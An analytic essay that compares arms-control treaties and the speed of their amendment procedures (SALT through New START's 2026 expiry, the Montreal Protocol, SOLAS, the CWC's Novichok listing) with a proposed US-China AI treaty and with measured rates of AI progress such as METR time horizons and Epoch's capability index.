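No treaty limiting strategic offensive weapons was in force between October 1977, when the Interim Agreement expired, and December 1994, when START I took effect. The United States and the Soviet Union observed limits anyway for about half of that time. This history contradicts the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, which describes New START's expiry as leaving the United States and Russia without a treaty-bound cap on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972.

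In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union each announced that it would keep to the expired Interim Agreement while they worked on SALT II. Carter signed SALT II in June 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and he asked the Senate to put off its vote. Each country promised to observe the treaty as long as the other did. President Reagan had campaigned against the treaty but continued to observe its limits. He accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985, but didn't abandon the limits until May 1986, five months after the treaty would have expired. That November the United States exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,320 multiple-warhead missile launchers and bombers with cruise missiles by fitting cruise missiles to another bomber.

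An informal promise to observe a treaty's limits needs no vote, so it is easy to extend or end, but it cannot readily deal with anything new. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the two sides could keep to the 1979 SALT II limits, but they could not settle the questions that the treaty's protocol had put off.

START II failed because the Russian parliament approved it in 2000 on the condition that the ABM Treaty survived. The ABM Treaty did not permit the defences President George W. Bush wanted against missiles from countries such as North Korea, and the United States withdrew from it in June 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Russia declared START II dead the next day. The United States later cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each without a treaty, but Russia kept multiple warheads on many of its own.

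New START nearly lapsed in 2021. The first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia would accept a freeze on all warheads and new verification measures, and Russia refused. President Biden agreed to the full five years two weeks after his inauguration. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, demanding that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join any future talks. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and now the exchange of data stopped too.

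Both governments said they would keep to the central limits, and as far as American intelligence could tell, Russia more or less did. The State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly at times. A small excess would hardly matter militarily, but the uncertainty shows how much less the United States knew without inspectors.

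### After New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. In January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires" (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

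Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed informally observing the limits for six months while talks resumed. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Trump instead called for a new and better treaty. His undersecretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START had left out, and to address China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part. On 11 February, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did.

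Six months later there was still no dialogue, and Russia saw no point in making further proposals, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, acknowledged that the United States was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads. But he said it had confirmed it was ready to return stored warheads to missiles and re-equip some bombers, in an interview summarised on Russian state television's news site (Mamrov, *Gatilov*, 2026). At the end of September, the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

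On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the leaders' peace declaration.

Either side could now expand its deployed arsenal quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load up to 800 nuclear weapons onto bombers, the first of them within days or weeks. It could add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and up to 400 to its land-based missiles over a longer period. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers. If both did everything possible, their deployed arsenals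 could nearly double. Much of the reduction under New START was always reversible because the treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed.

### Why renegotiation was possible

On the hopeful view of serial renegotiation, the treaties followed a slowly changing balance of power. The move from SALT I to SALT II fits this pattern well. Unequal launcher limits made sense while only the United States had MIRVs, and the two sides replaced them with equal limits as the Soviet Union caught up.

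The rest of the record fits poorly with the idea that treaties follow the balance of power. By the Pentagon's figures, the Soviet share of the two countries' strategic warheads was about 30 per cent in 1972 and about 31 per cent at the start of 1978, then rose to 44 per cent by the start of 1981. The balance moved by more than four points a year for three years, under limits that Ford and Brezhnev had outlined in 1974. A much larger shift in overall power followed in the 1990s, when Russia lost its empire and much of its economy. If the treaties had followed the balance of power, Russia should have had to accept lower limits than the United States, but every later strategic treaty set equal limits. START II would have required more of Russia than of the United States, but it never entered into force.

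A better explanation for the absence of war is that neither country could win one. A side that starts with even odds can raise its chance of winning by at most 50 percentage points, so if war would destroy a third or more of the benefits, no shift is large enough to meet Powell's or Krainin's conditions for war. A nuclear war would have destroyed far more than a third. Under the theory, Washington and Moscow could therefore have avoided war however fast the warhead count changed, so their success is weak evidence about whether small steps would keep the peace between rivals who could survive a war.

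American officials partly understood this at the time. Kissinger told Congress in 1972 that beyond a certain level of sufficiency, differences in numbers are not conclusive (Krepon, *Why MIRV?*). During preparations for SALT II, National Security Council staff argued that American submarines could still retaliate even if Soviet missiles became able to destroy every Minuteman silo.

Yet leaders acted as though the balance mattered. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, worried constantly that Soviet missiles could carry heavier payloads. Green and Long find that successive administrations believed the nuclear balance would influence allies and rivals even when neither side could disarm the other, and spent heavily on weapons accurate enough to destroy silos. Governments with secure arsenals could survive shifts in the balance, but they still cared about them. It also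 seems significant that Russia abandoned START II over missile defences, which threatened its ability to retaliate in a way that a few hundred extra American warheads would not have.

Norris and Cochran argue that the treaties mostly recorded what each side already planned. START I, they say, would remove weapons already due for retirement. The Minuteman II missiles, for example, would reach the end of their 30-year lives by 1998, just as the reductions finished, and the Navy had already scheduled its 23 oldest missile submarines to leave service between 1994 and 1999. The treaty let almost every new weapon go ahead. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, argues more mildly that all the reductions since the 1980s happened because the two governments decided they needed fewer weapons as relations improved, and then wrote the lower numbers into treaties.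 SORT is the clearest case, since Bush had announced its limits six months before he signed it. The American summary in *MIRV*, a page on a Minuteman history site, says that New START's limits came from analysis Pentagon planners had already done.

Treaties sometimes helped the armed forces get new weapons. The American chiefs of staff did not endorse SALT II until a week after the public learned that President Carter would buy the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Green and Long suspect that the two decisions were connected.

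But this account leaves out some real concessions. The Soviet Union gave up recently built SS-20s under the INF Treaty and half of its largest missiles under START I. Norris and Cochran accept that it had to retire more and newer weapons than the United States did. SALT I may also have stopped the Soviet Union from building more land-based missiles. According to American briefing notes from 1972, it might not have intended to build more, but it could no longer do so for five years without breaking the agreement. Treaties also shaped military plans as well as reflecting them. The Federation of American Scientists says that both countries designed their current modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits. Military planners benefit from knowing roughly what a rival will have in ten years, even if the rival would have chosen something similar anyway.

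Most of the numbers in the treaties reflected what each side already planned to build, and errors in those numbers were not dangerous because both arsenals could survive a first strike. Neither condition is guaranteed for an AI agreement. If one country's AI could disable the other's forces, or if both countries planned to build as fast as they could, negotiators would have a much harder job than those who worked on SALT I in 1972.

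### Treaties and the speed of weapons

From SALT I to New START, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) signed a new strategic treaty every seven or eight years on average. Weapons changed at a similar pace. The United States introduced new submarine missiles in 1971, 1979 and 1990, and new land-based missiles in 1970 and 1986. Because silos and submarines took years to build and satellites could photograph the work, negotiators could usually anticipate the next generation of weapons.

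The negotiations fell badly behind on MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can be aimed at separate targets. The United States tested them before the first round of talks had properly begun and deployed them two years before SALT I. The two countries agreed in 1974 to cap the number of MIRVed missiles. They signed a treaty containing the cap in 1979 but never brought it into force. The first legally binding limit on strategic warheads took effect in December 1994, 24 years after the first Minuteman III entered service. By then the Cold War was over and both countries wanted fewer warheads for other reasons.

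Each renewal did not make the next one easier. Sixteen years have passed since New START, the longest interval in the series, although the missiles and warheads it counted changed less in that time than they had in the 1970s. The politics did change, above all because of the war in Ukraine, but also because China's arsenal grew. Because the technology changed slowly, the United States and Russia had plenty of time to negotiate a successor, but they did not agree on one.

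## Comparing treaties: how fast agreements can be amended

When changes in weapons made an arms treaty outdated, Washington and Moscow usually had to write a new one. Many other treaties include a faster way to change particular terms, so a revision can take effect within a year or two. Faster revisions matter for step-by-step renegotiation because the balance of power shifts less between one revision and the next.

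### Why ordinary amendment is slow

An ordinary amendment goes through much the same stages as a new treaty. Governments negotiate a text and sign or adopt it. Each government must then ratify it, which means formally agreeing to be bound. In many countries, ratification requires a vote in the legislature. The amendment takes effect only when enough governments have ratified it.

Even routine amendments can take many years. In November 1991 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, voted to give one of its committees a formal place in its founding convention. Two-thirds of the members had to accept the amendment, which would then come into force twelve months later (IMO 1991). It came into force in December 2008, 17 years after the vote. Another amendment to the same convention, adopted in November 1993, took nine years (United Nations, *Amendments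 to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, 1993). Most governments probably had no objection to the committee's new legal status but no reason to hurry either.

Ratification can also leave countries bound by different versions of the same treaty. By September 2007, 186 of the 191 parties to the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had ratified its 1990 amendment, but only 132 had ratified the one agreed in 1999. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) gives these counts. An agreement between the United States and China would need only two ratifications, but either country could hold it up alone, as the US Senate did with SALT II.

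### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allows governments to make "adjustments" as well as amendments. An adjustment can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, bring forward a deadline or revise the official estimate of how much harm the chemical does, but it cannot add a new chemical.

Governments draw on regular assessments by expert panels, and the secretariat circulates any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries present and a majority of the others. Either group can therefore block an adjustment, but no single country can. The decision takes effect six months after the official notice goes out. It binds every party,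 including those that voted against it, and doesn't require ratification.

One of the largest adjustments concerned hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had adopted as a less harmful substitute for older refrigerants. On 14 March 2007 the United States proposed ending their use ten years sooner, according to the U.S. government's *Montreal Protocol Amendments*. The parties agreed on a faster phase-out that September. UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* moved the production freeze for developing countries from 2016 to 2013. The industry body EFCTC expected the change to take effect before June 2008, less than 15 months after the American proposal.

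Earlier adjustments took about eight months from adoption to entry into force. The parties adopted one set on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They adopted another set on 7 December 1995, and most of it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The six-month wait starts with the official notice, so in each case about two months passed before the notice went out.

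### Tacit acceptance in shipping

Shipping treaties once required a fixed proportion of governments to accept each amendment, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO) says caused long delays. IMO's solution was "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment enters into force on a set date unless enough governments object first, so a government that does not respond is counted as accepting it.

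The main example is the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Any member government can propose a change to most of its technical rules. A committee of governments adopts the change by a two-thirds vote. Governments then have two years to object, though the committee can shorten this to as little as one year. The change fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends, except for the governments that objected. Changes to the treaty's main articles still require explicit acceptance.

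The committee used this procedure in May 2024 to adopt a rule requiring ships' masters to report containers lost overboard. The rule took effect about 19 months later, according to IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) could often amend its rules faster than it does. *Future IMO and ILO Legislation* (2025) reports that changes to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) now normally take effect only once every four years, with the next date on 1 January 2028. A change adopted in late 2026 would miss that date because at least 18 months must pass between adoption and entry into force. Without an exception, it would have to wait until 2032. The four-year cycle gives shipbuilders a stable set of rules, but an AI agreement with a similar cycle would be out of date most of the time.

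### Adding a nerve agent to a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what countries must declare and inspectors may check. Any member can propose a change. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) evaluates the proposal, and the organisation's Executive Council then makes a recommendation. If the Council favours the change and no country objects within 90 days, it passes. A single objection sends it to a conference of all members, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The procedure covers only administrative and technical matters, so members cannot use it to change the basic ban.

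In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The poison was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) sets out what followed. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals. The Council recommended the change on 14 January 2019, one country objected, and the conference adopted it on 27 November. According to OPCW (2020), the change took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the official notice. CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, noted that governments did not have to take any further step to accept it.

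The whole procedure took nearly 20 months. Without the objection, it could have finished in about twelve.

Russia was the objector, and it changed its position once the other members accepted its proposal to list additional chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Agreement within two years was impressive given how bitter the dispute over Salisbury was. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, calls it "a temporary island of cooperation in a sea of political gridlock".

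But a fast procedure is of little use if governments won't start it, and the longest delay came before anyone made a proposal. Kelle points out that the lists had not changed since the treaty took effect in 1997, although published accounts had alleged for years that Soviet scientists had worked on nerve agents more toxic than those listed. Governments put the subject on the agenda only after a poisoning.

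Two features of the treaty limit the damage from an outdated list. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, so using a Novichok was illegal even before the list included it. The new entries also describe families of molecules, which can include chemicals that nobody has made yet. An AI agreement might similarly ban a broad kind of dangerous system and use numerical thresholds mainly to decide what inspectors check. However, rivals can disagree about what a broad ban covers.

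### Commissions between two rivals

SALT I and the ABM Treaty had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, so neither could be outvoted. In December 1972 the two countries set up the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with problems under these agreements. It met in private at least twice a year. Either side could raise a question, but both had to agree on the answer. The commission could agree on procedures and interpretations and discuss amendments, but it could not amend the agreements itself.

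One of the first jobs of the US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission was to settle how each side would dismantle the weapons it was replacing. It began meeting in spring 1973, and the procedures were signed about 13 months later, in July 1974. In early 1975 the United States complained that the Soviet Union seemed to be using an air-defence radar in missile tests, which the ABM Treaty restricted. The activity soon stopped, but the two sides did not agree on a written interpretation of the rule until November 1978. Quiet talks could evidently change behaviour much faster than they could produce an agreed text.

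The commission did much worse when the question was how far one side could build up its defences. In November 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a line between the missile defences that the ABM Treaty restricted and defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty did not restrict. Russia's real concern was whether the new American systems would weaken its deterrent, though much of the argument was about interceptor speeds and test targets. The two sides signed an agreement 46 months later, in September 1997, but it never entered into force.

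New START created a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, with slightly more power. Under Article XV, it could change the treaty's technical protocol without a new ratification if both sides agreed and the change didn't affect "substantive rights or obligations". From 2018 Russia complained that the American method of converting some bombers and submarine launch tubes did not rule out using them for nuclear weapons again. The commission had not resolved the complaint five years later, when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Russia had already called off a commission meeting planned for Cairo in late November 2022, and the United States could not convene one without Russia.

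### When governments choose short agreements

A treaty can also have an end date, which forces its members to negotiate again. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos modelled this choice in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her model, two governments expect to gain from an agreement but can learn how the gains will be divided only by living under it. If they sign a permanent agreement, one of them may be stuck with a bad deal. If they sign a short one, they can correct the division later, but they have to go through another negotiation.

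The model predicts that short agreements are more attractive when there is more uncertainty about who will gain, and less attractive when negotiating costs are high. They are also less useful when there is a lot of "noise", meaning variation in results that the agreement did not cause, because the governments then learn little from a few years' experience. Noise could be a serious problem for an AI agreement. If Chinese developers caught up under a cap on compute, for instance, it might be hard to tell whether the cap or better ideas had helped them.

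A simple calculation, not taken from Koremenos, illustrates the tradeoff between renegotiating often and keeping outdated terms. Suppose each renegotiation imposes a burden of 4 units, and outdated terms impose a yearly burden that starts at zero after each revision and grows by 2 units with each year that passes. If the governments renegotiate every T years, the average yearly burden is 4/T from negotiating plus T from outdated terms, which is lowest when T is 2. If terms go out of date four times as fast, the best interval falls only to one year. Governments that minimized this total would renegotiate more often as AI sped up, but in this example each revision would have to correct a mismatch twice as large as before.

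Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely. West Germany and Italy, which would be giving up nuclear weapons, did not want to commit permanently before they knew how the treaty would affect their civilian nuclear industries. They compromised on a 25-year term with reviews every five years, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. The extension fits the model well, since by then the members had learned how the treaty worked. Her later article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) found support for the same general idea in a random sample of treaties on several subjects.

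Koremenos studied a closer parallel to the problem of shifting power, the international coffee agreements, in another article, *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (2002). From 1962, exporting and importing countries used quotas to support the price of coffee. Each agreement lasted only five or six years, so members could regularly revise the terms as their bargaining positions changed. The system lasted until 1989, though with long periods when no quotas were in force, and broke down when members could not agree on new quotas.

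The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty chose its length before they knew who would gain from it. That may be the best argument for settling the timetable of an AI agreement early. Once one side is sure that time favours it, it has less reason to accept a fixed date for reopening the terms, unless it expects to win better terms then.

### A draft treaty for AI

The most detailed proposal for AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes the full text of a treaty led by the United States and China. Four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote it. MIRI is a research group that believes superhuman AI built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Its *Summary* (2026) presents the treaty as an example of what governments might sign.

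The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |

Scher and colleagues propose banning further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. They chose a ceiling slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in August 2025. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

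A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. The head of the technical body could change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and each Council member would have a veto. Amendments to the treaty's main articles would need only the Council's consensus. Other countries could recommend amendments but not vote on them. The Council would also hold a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues say this interval may need to be shorter.

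No existing treaty described here lets an official act so quickly, but the change would lapse after 30 days if either Washington or Beijing stayed silent. Under tacit acceptance, silence counts as consent. Adopting that rule here, so that a change stood unless a Council member objected, would prevent changes from lapsing through inattention, but a determined government could still block them.

The proposal would build up to these limits in six stages. The United States and China would begin by issuing a joint declaration and tracking AI chips. They would then set up secure communications, exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential systems, and warn each other before large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used, and in the fourth the full treaty would take effect. The last two stages cover preparing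 for superintelligence and eventually building it safely. The stages have no dates and depend on political will, so AI could advance a long way while the two governments were still exchanging information.

Leaving would be hard by design. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it could face sabotage or military action if it then pursued superintelligence. In bargaining-model terms, these rules would make each side's outside option much worse. It is doubtful that anyone could enforce them against the United States or China.

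### The EU's compute threshold

European Union law already includes a compute threshold with its own updating procedure. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in response to developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

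The Commission consults experts from the member states and then adopts a "delegated act", a regulation that fills in or changes the details of a law. The European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, can block it within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold applies in every member state. Preparing the act also takes time, but the procedure is still much faster than passing a law. The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024.

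The EU can do this because its members have already given common institutions the power to make binding law. Two rivals would probably not give a similar body that much authority over their own AI programmes. Even in the EU, the Commission can change only the details of the Act, and changing its essential elements would require a new law.

### Amendment times and the pace of AI

A fixed FLOP limit permits more capable AI as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), estimates a factor of about six. After m months, the same compute can therefore achieve what would have required 3^(m/12) or 6^(m/12) times as much at the start.

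| Procedure | Months | Gain at threefold a year | Gain at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, shortest objection period only | 3 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment on HCFCs, from proposal | About 14 | 3.6 times | 8 times |
| SOLAS rule on lost containers, from adoption | About 19 | 5.7 times | 17 times |
| Listing of Novichok agents, from proposal | About 20 | 6.2 times | 20 times |

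If amending an AI treaty took as long as the Novichok listing did, a limit that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would need to fall to about 1.6 × 10²³ by the time the change took effect, or to 5 × 10²² at the faster rate. The compute needed to train a model that is illegal today would fall a hundredfold in 4.2 years, or in 2.6 years at the faster rate. If the treaty had not been amended by then, developers could train such a model with 10²² FLOP, at the bottom of the range that requires approval.

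The draft treaty tries to prevent this by also restricting research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues argue that lowering the thresholds would not be enough for long, because inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The draft covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would need to monitor clusters of about two H100s after two years to keep the same control over capabilities.

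Building the expected trend into a treaty's original terms can reduce the need for amendments. The Montreal Protocol's limits, for example, fall on dates set years in advance. Suppose an AI treaty automatically cut its FLOP limit by a factor of three each year, but algorithms improved sixfold each year. After 20 months the limit would be too high by a factor of 3.2, compared with 20 if it had stayed fixed. The governments would then need amendments only to correct the forecast. A schedule would not help much with a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own.

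These figures show how quickly a limit becomes outdated, not how quickly relative power shifts. In the earlier illustration, power moved by one point a month and the threshold for collapse was about two points. At that rate, a 14-month procedure would let 14 points build up, and a 30-day procedure about one.

### Where fast procedures run into trouble

The quick amendment procedures work best when a change doesn't greatly affect who gains, which is why most are restricted to technical matters. In an AI agreement, though, the technical limits could determine who is ahead. Suppose the United States leads because it has more chips, while Chinese developers get more out of each chip. A lower cap on compute would take away much of the American advantage and leave the Chinese one intact. Negotiators would soon be arguing about the balance of power, as they did over missile interceptors in the 1990s,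 and an expert body could not settle that argument.

Governments agree to tacit acceptance partly because they can usually opt out of a shipping rule they dislike without leaving the treaty. A few exceptions may do little harm in a treaty with more than a hundred members, but a single exception can undo the whole rule in an agreement between two rivals. If China refused a lower limit, the United States would be unlikely to keep to it alone. Weighted blocking rights have a similar problem. If an AI treaty copied SOLAS and let countries with half of the world's AI chips block a change, the United States could probably block one by itself.

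Each revision also gives governments a chance to ask for something else. Russia got its own chemicals added to the list along with the Novichoks. At the 2007 ozone meeting, Colombia and Brazil said that a faster phase-out depended on adequate funding, according to IISD. Those demands were fairly easy to meet because a fund to help developing countries with the cost already existed and had received more than $2 billion in pledges. Demands for advanced chips or access to frontier models would be much harder to meet, and meeting them might invite further demands, as in Fearon's model of territorial concessions.

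Governments could limit this by allowing quick changes only to a short list of numbers and leaving everything else until a fixed date. In 2007, for example, the parties to the Montreal Protocol sped up the phase-out of HCFCs without reopening the rest of the treaty. But if power shifted substantially before the fixed date, the stronger side might veto changes to the numbers to force an early renegotiation of the rest of the agreement.

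## Measurements of AI progress: smooth trends and sudden jumps

Even a fast amendment procedure takes weeks, so governments can use it to keep up only with changes in AI that take longer than that. The two best-known measures of AI progress have risen fairly steadily for years, but both are averages over many tasks, and neither measures the balance of power between countries. Their steady rise is therefore limited evidence that rivals could renegotiate step by step.

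### How the two measures work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled contractors to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

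chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

A model with a two-hour horizon may do some two-hour tasks reliably and always fail at others, rather than succeeding half the time at each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

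The research group Epoch AI takes a broader approach. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines at least four test scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen tests, according to Epoch AI's report on its work in 2025. The method comes from Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper. It gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts that the model will score

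1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so it can compare two models that were never run on the same test. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

### Where the trends stand

In METR's first dataset, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR 2026). Growth has been faster since late 2024. The horizon rose from 22 minutes for OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to 4.8 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, though METR could not rule out 60 hours.

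By then METR was running out of hard tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse when a task required judgment. The models also designed tests for METR's staff, who didn't consider any of them useful.

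Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on Epoch's index in early November, at 174, up from the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Epoch AI found that the best score rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break to the scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. However, the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could fall anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch did not compare this model with a smooth exponential curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

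The most likely cause of the speed-up is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their recent training on that kind of work.

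The growth rate may have risen again since then. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the index with 154 in November 2025, and the record has risen by 20 points in a year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research explained perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The group, which forecasts AI progress professionally, called the result "very unexpected".

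The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training a year later. If so, neither company's progress has sped up twice. The two explanations have very different implications for 2027, and the public data can't yet show which is right.

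It is also unclear whether Anthropic's progress sped up or jumped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in growth otherwise, but thinks the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the same scores and found they also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.6 times as fast as before. The difference matters for an agreement because faster growth opens a gap between rivals over many months, while a jump opens it on the day a model is ready.

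### Why a smooth average can contain a jump

Suppose an index is the plain average of 40 tests, and a new model raises the score on one of them from 10 to 90 per cent. The average rises by only two points. If that test measured the ability to break into military networks, those two points would matter more than any other gain that year. Epoch's method is more sophisticated than a plain average, but it can also hide a large jump in one ability. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that when GPT-6 Astra first came out, Epoch gave it 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167 for software. Arms negotiators met a similar problem when MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, increased the number of warheads while the number of launchers stayed steady.

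Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which each extra point always means the same amount of extra ability, as each extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, apparently smooth progress may reflect the scale as much as the models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty climbs steadily. If a model improved at a constant rate, its time horizon would therefore rise quickly from three minutes to 30 and then take much longer to reach five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. The best measured horizon rose from about nine minutes to 30 between November 2023 and October 2024, and some of that rise may have occurred because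 longer tasks in this range are barely harder.

Tests that are too easy also conceal differences. If one model scores 97 per cent and its successor 99, the successor may be slightly or vastly better. Harder tests are expensive because people have to attempt them first. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and used estimates for the others. That spring, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent AI models by up to 20 per cent and changed those for older models less (METR 2026).

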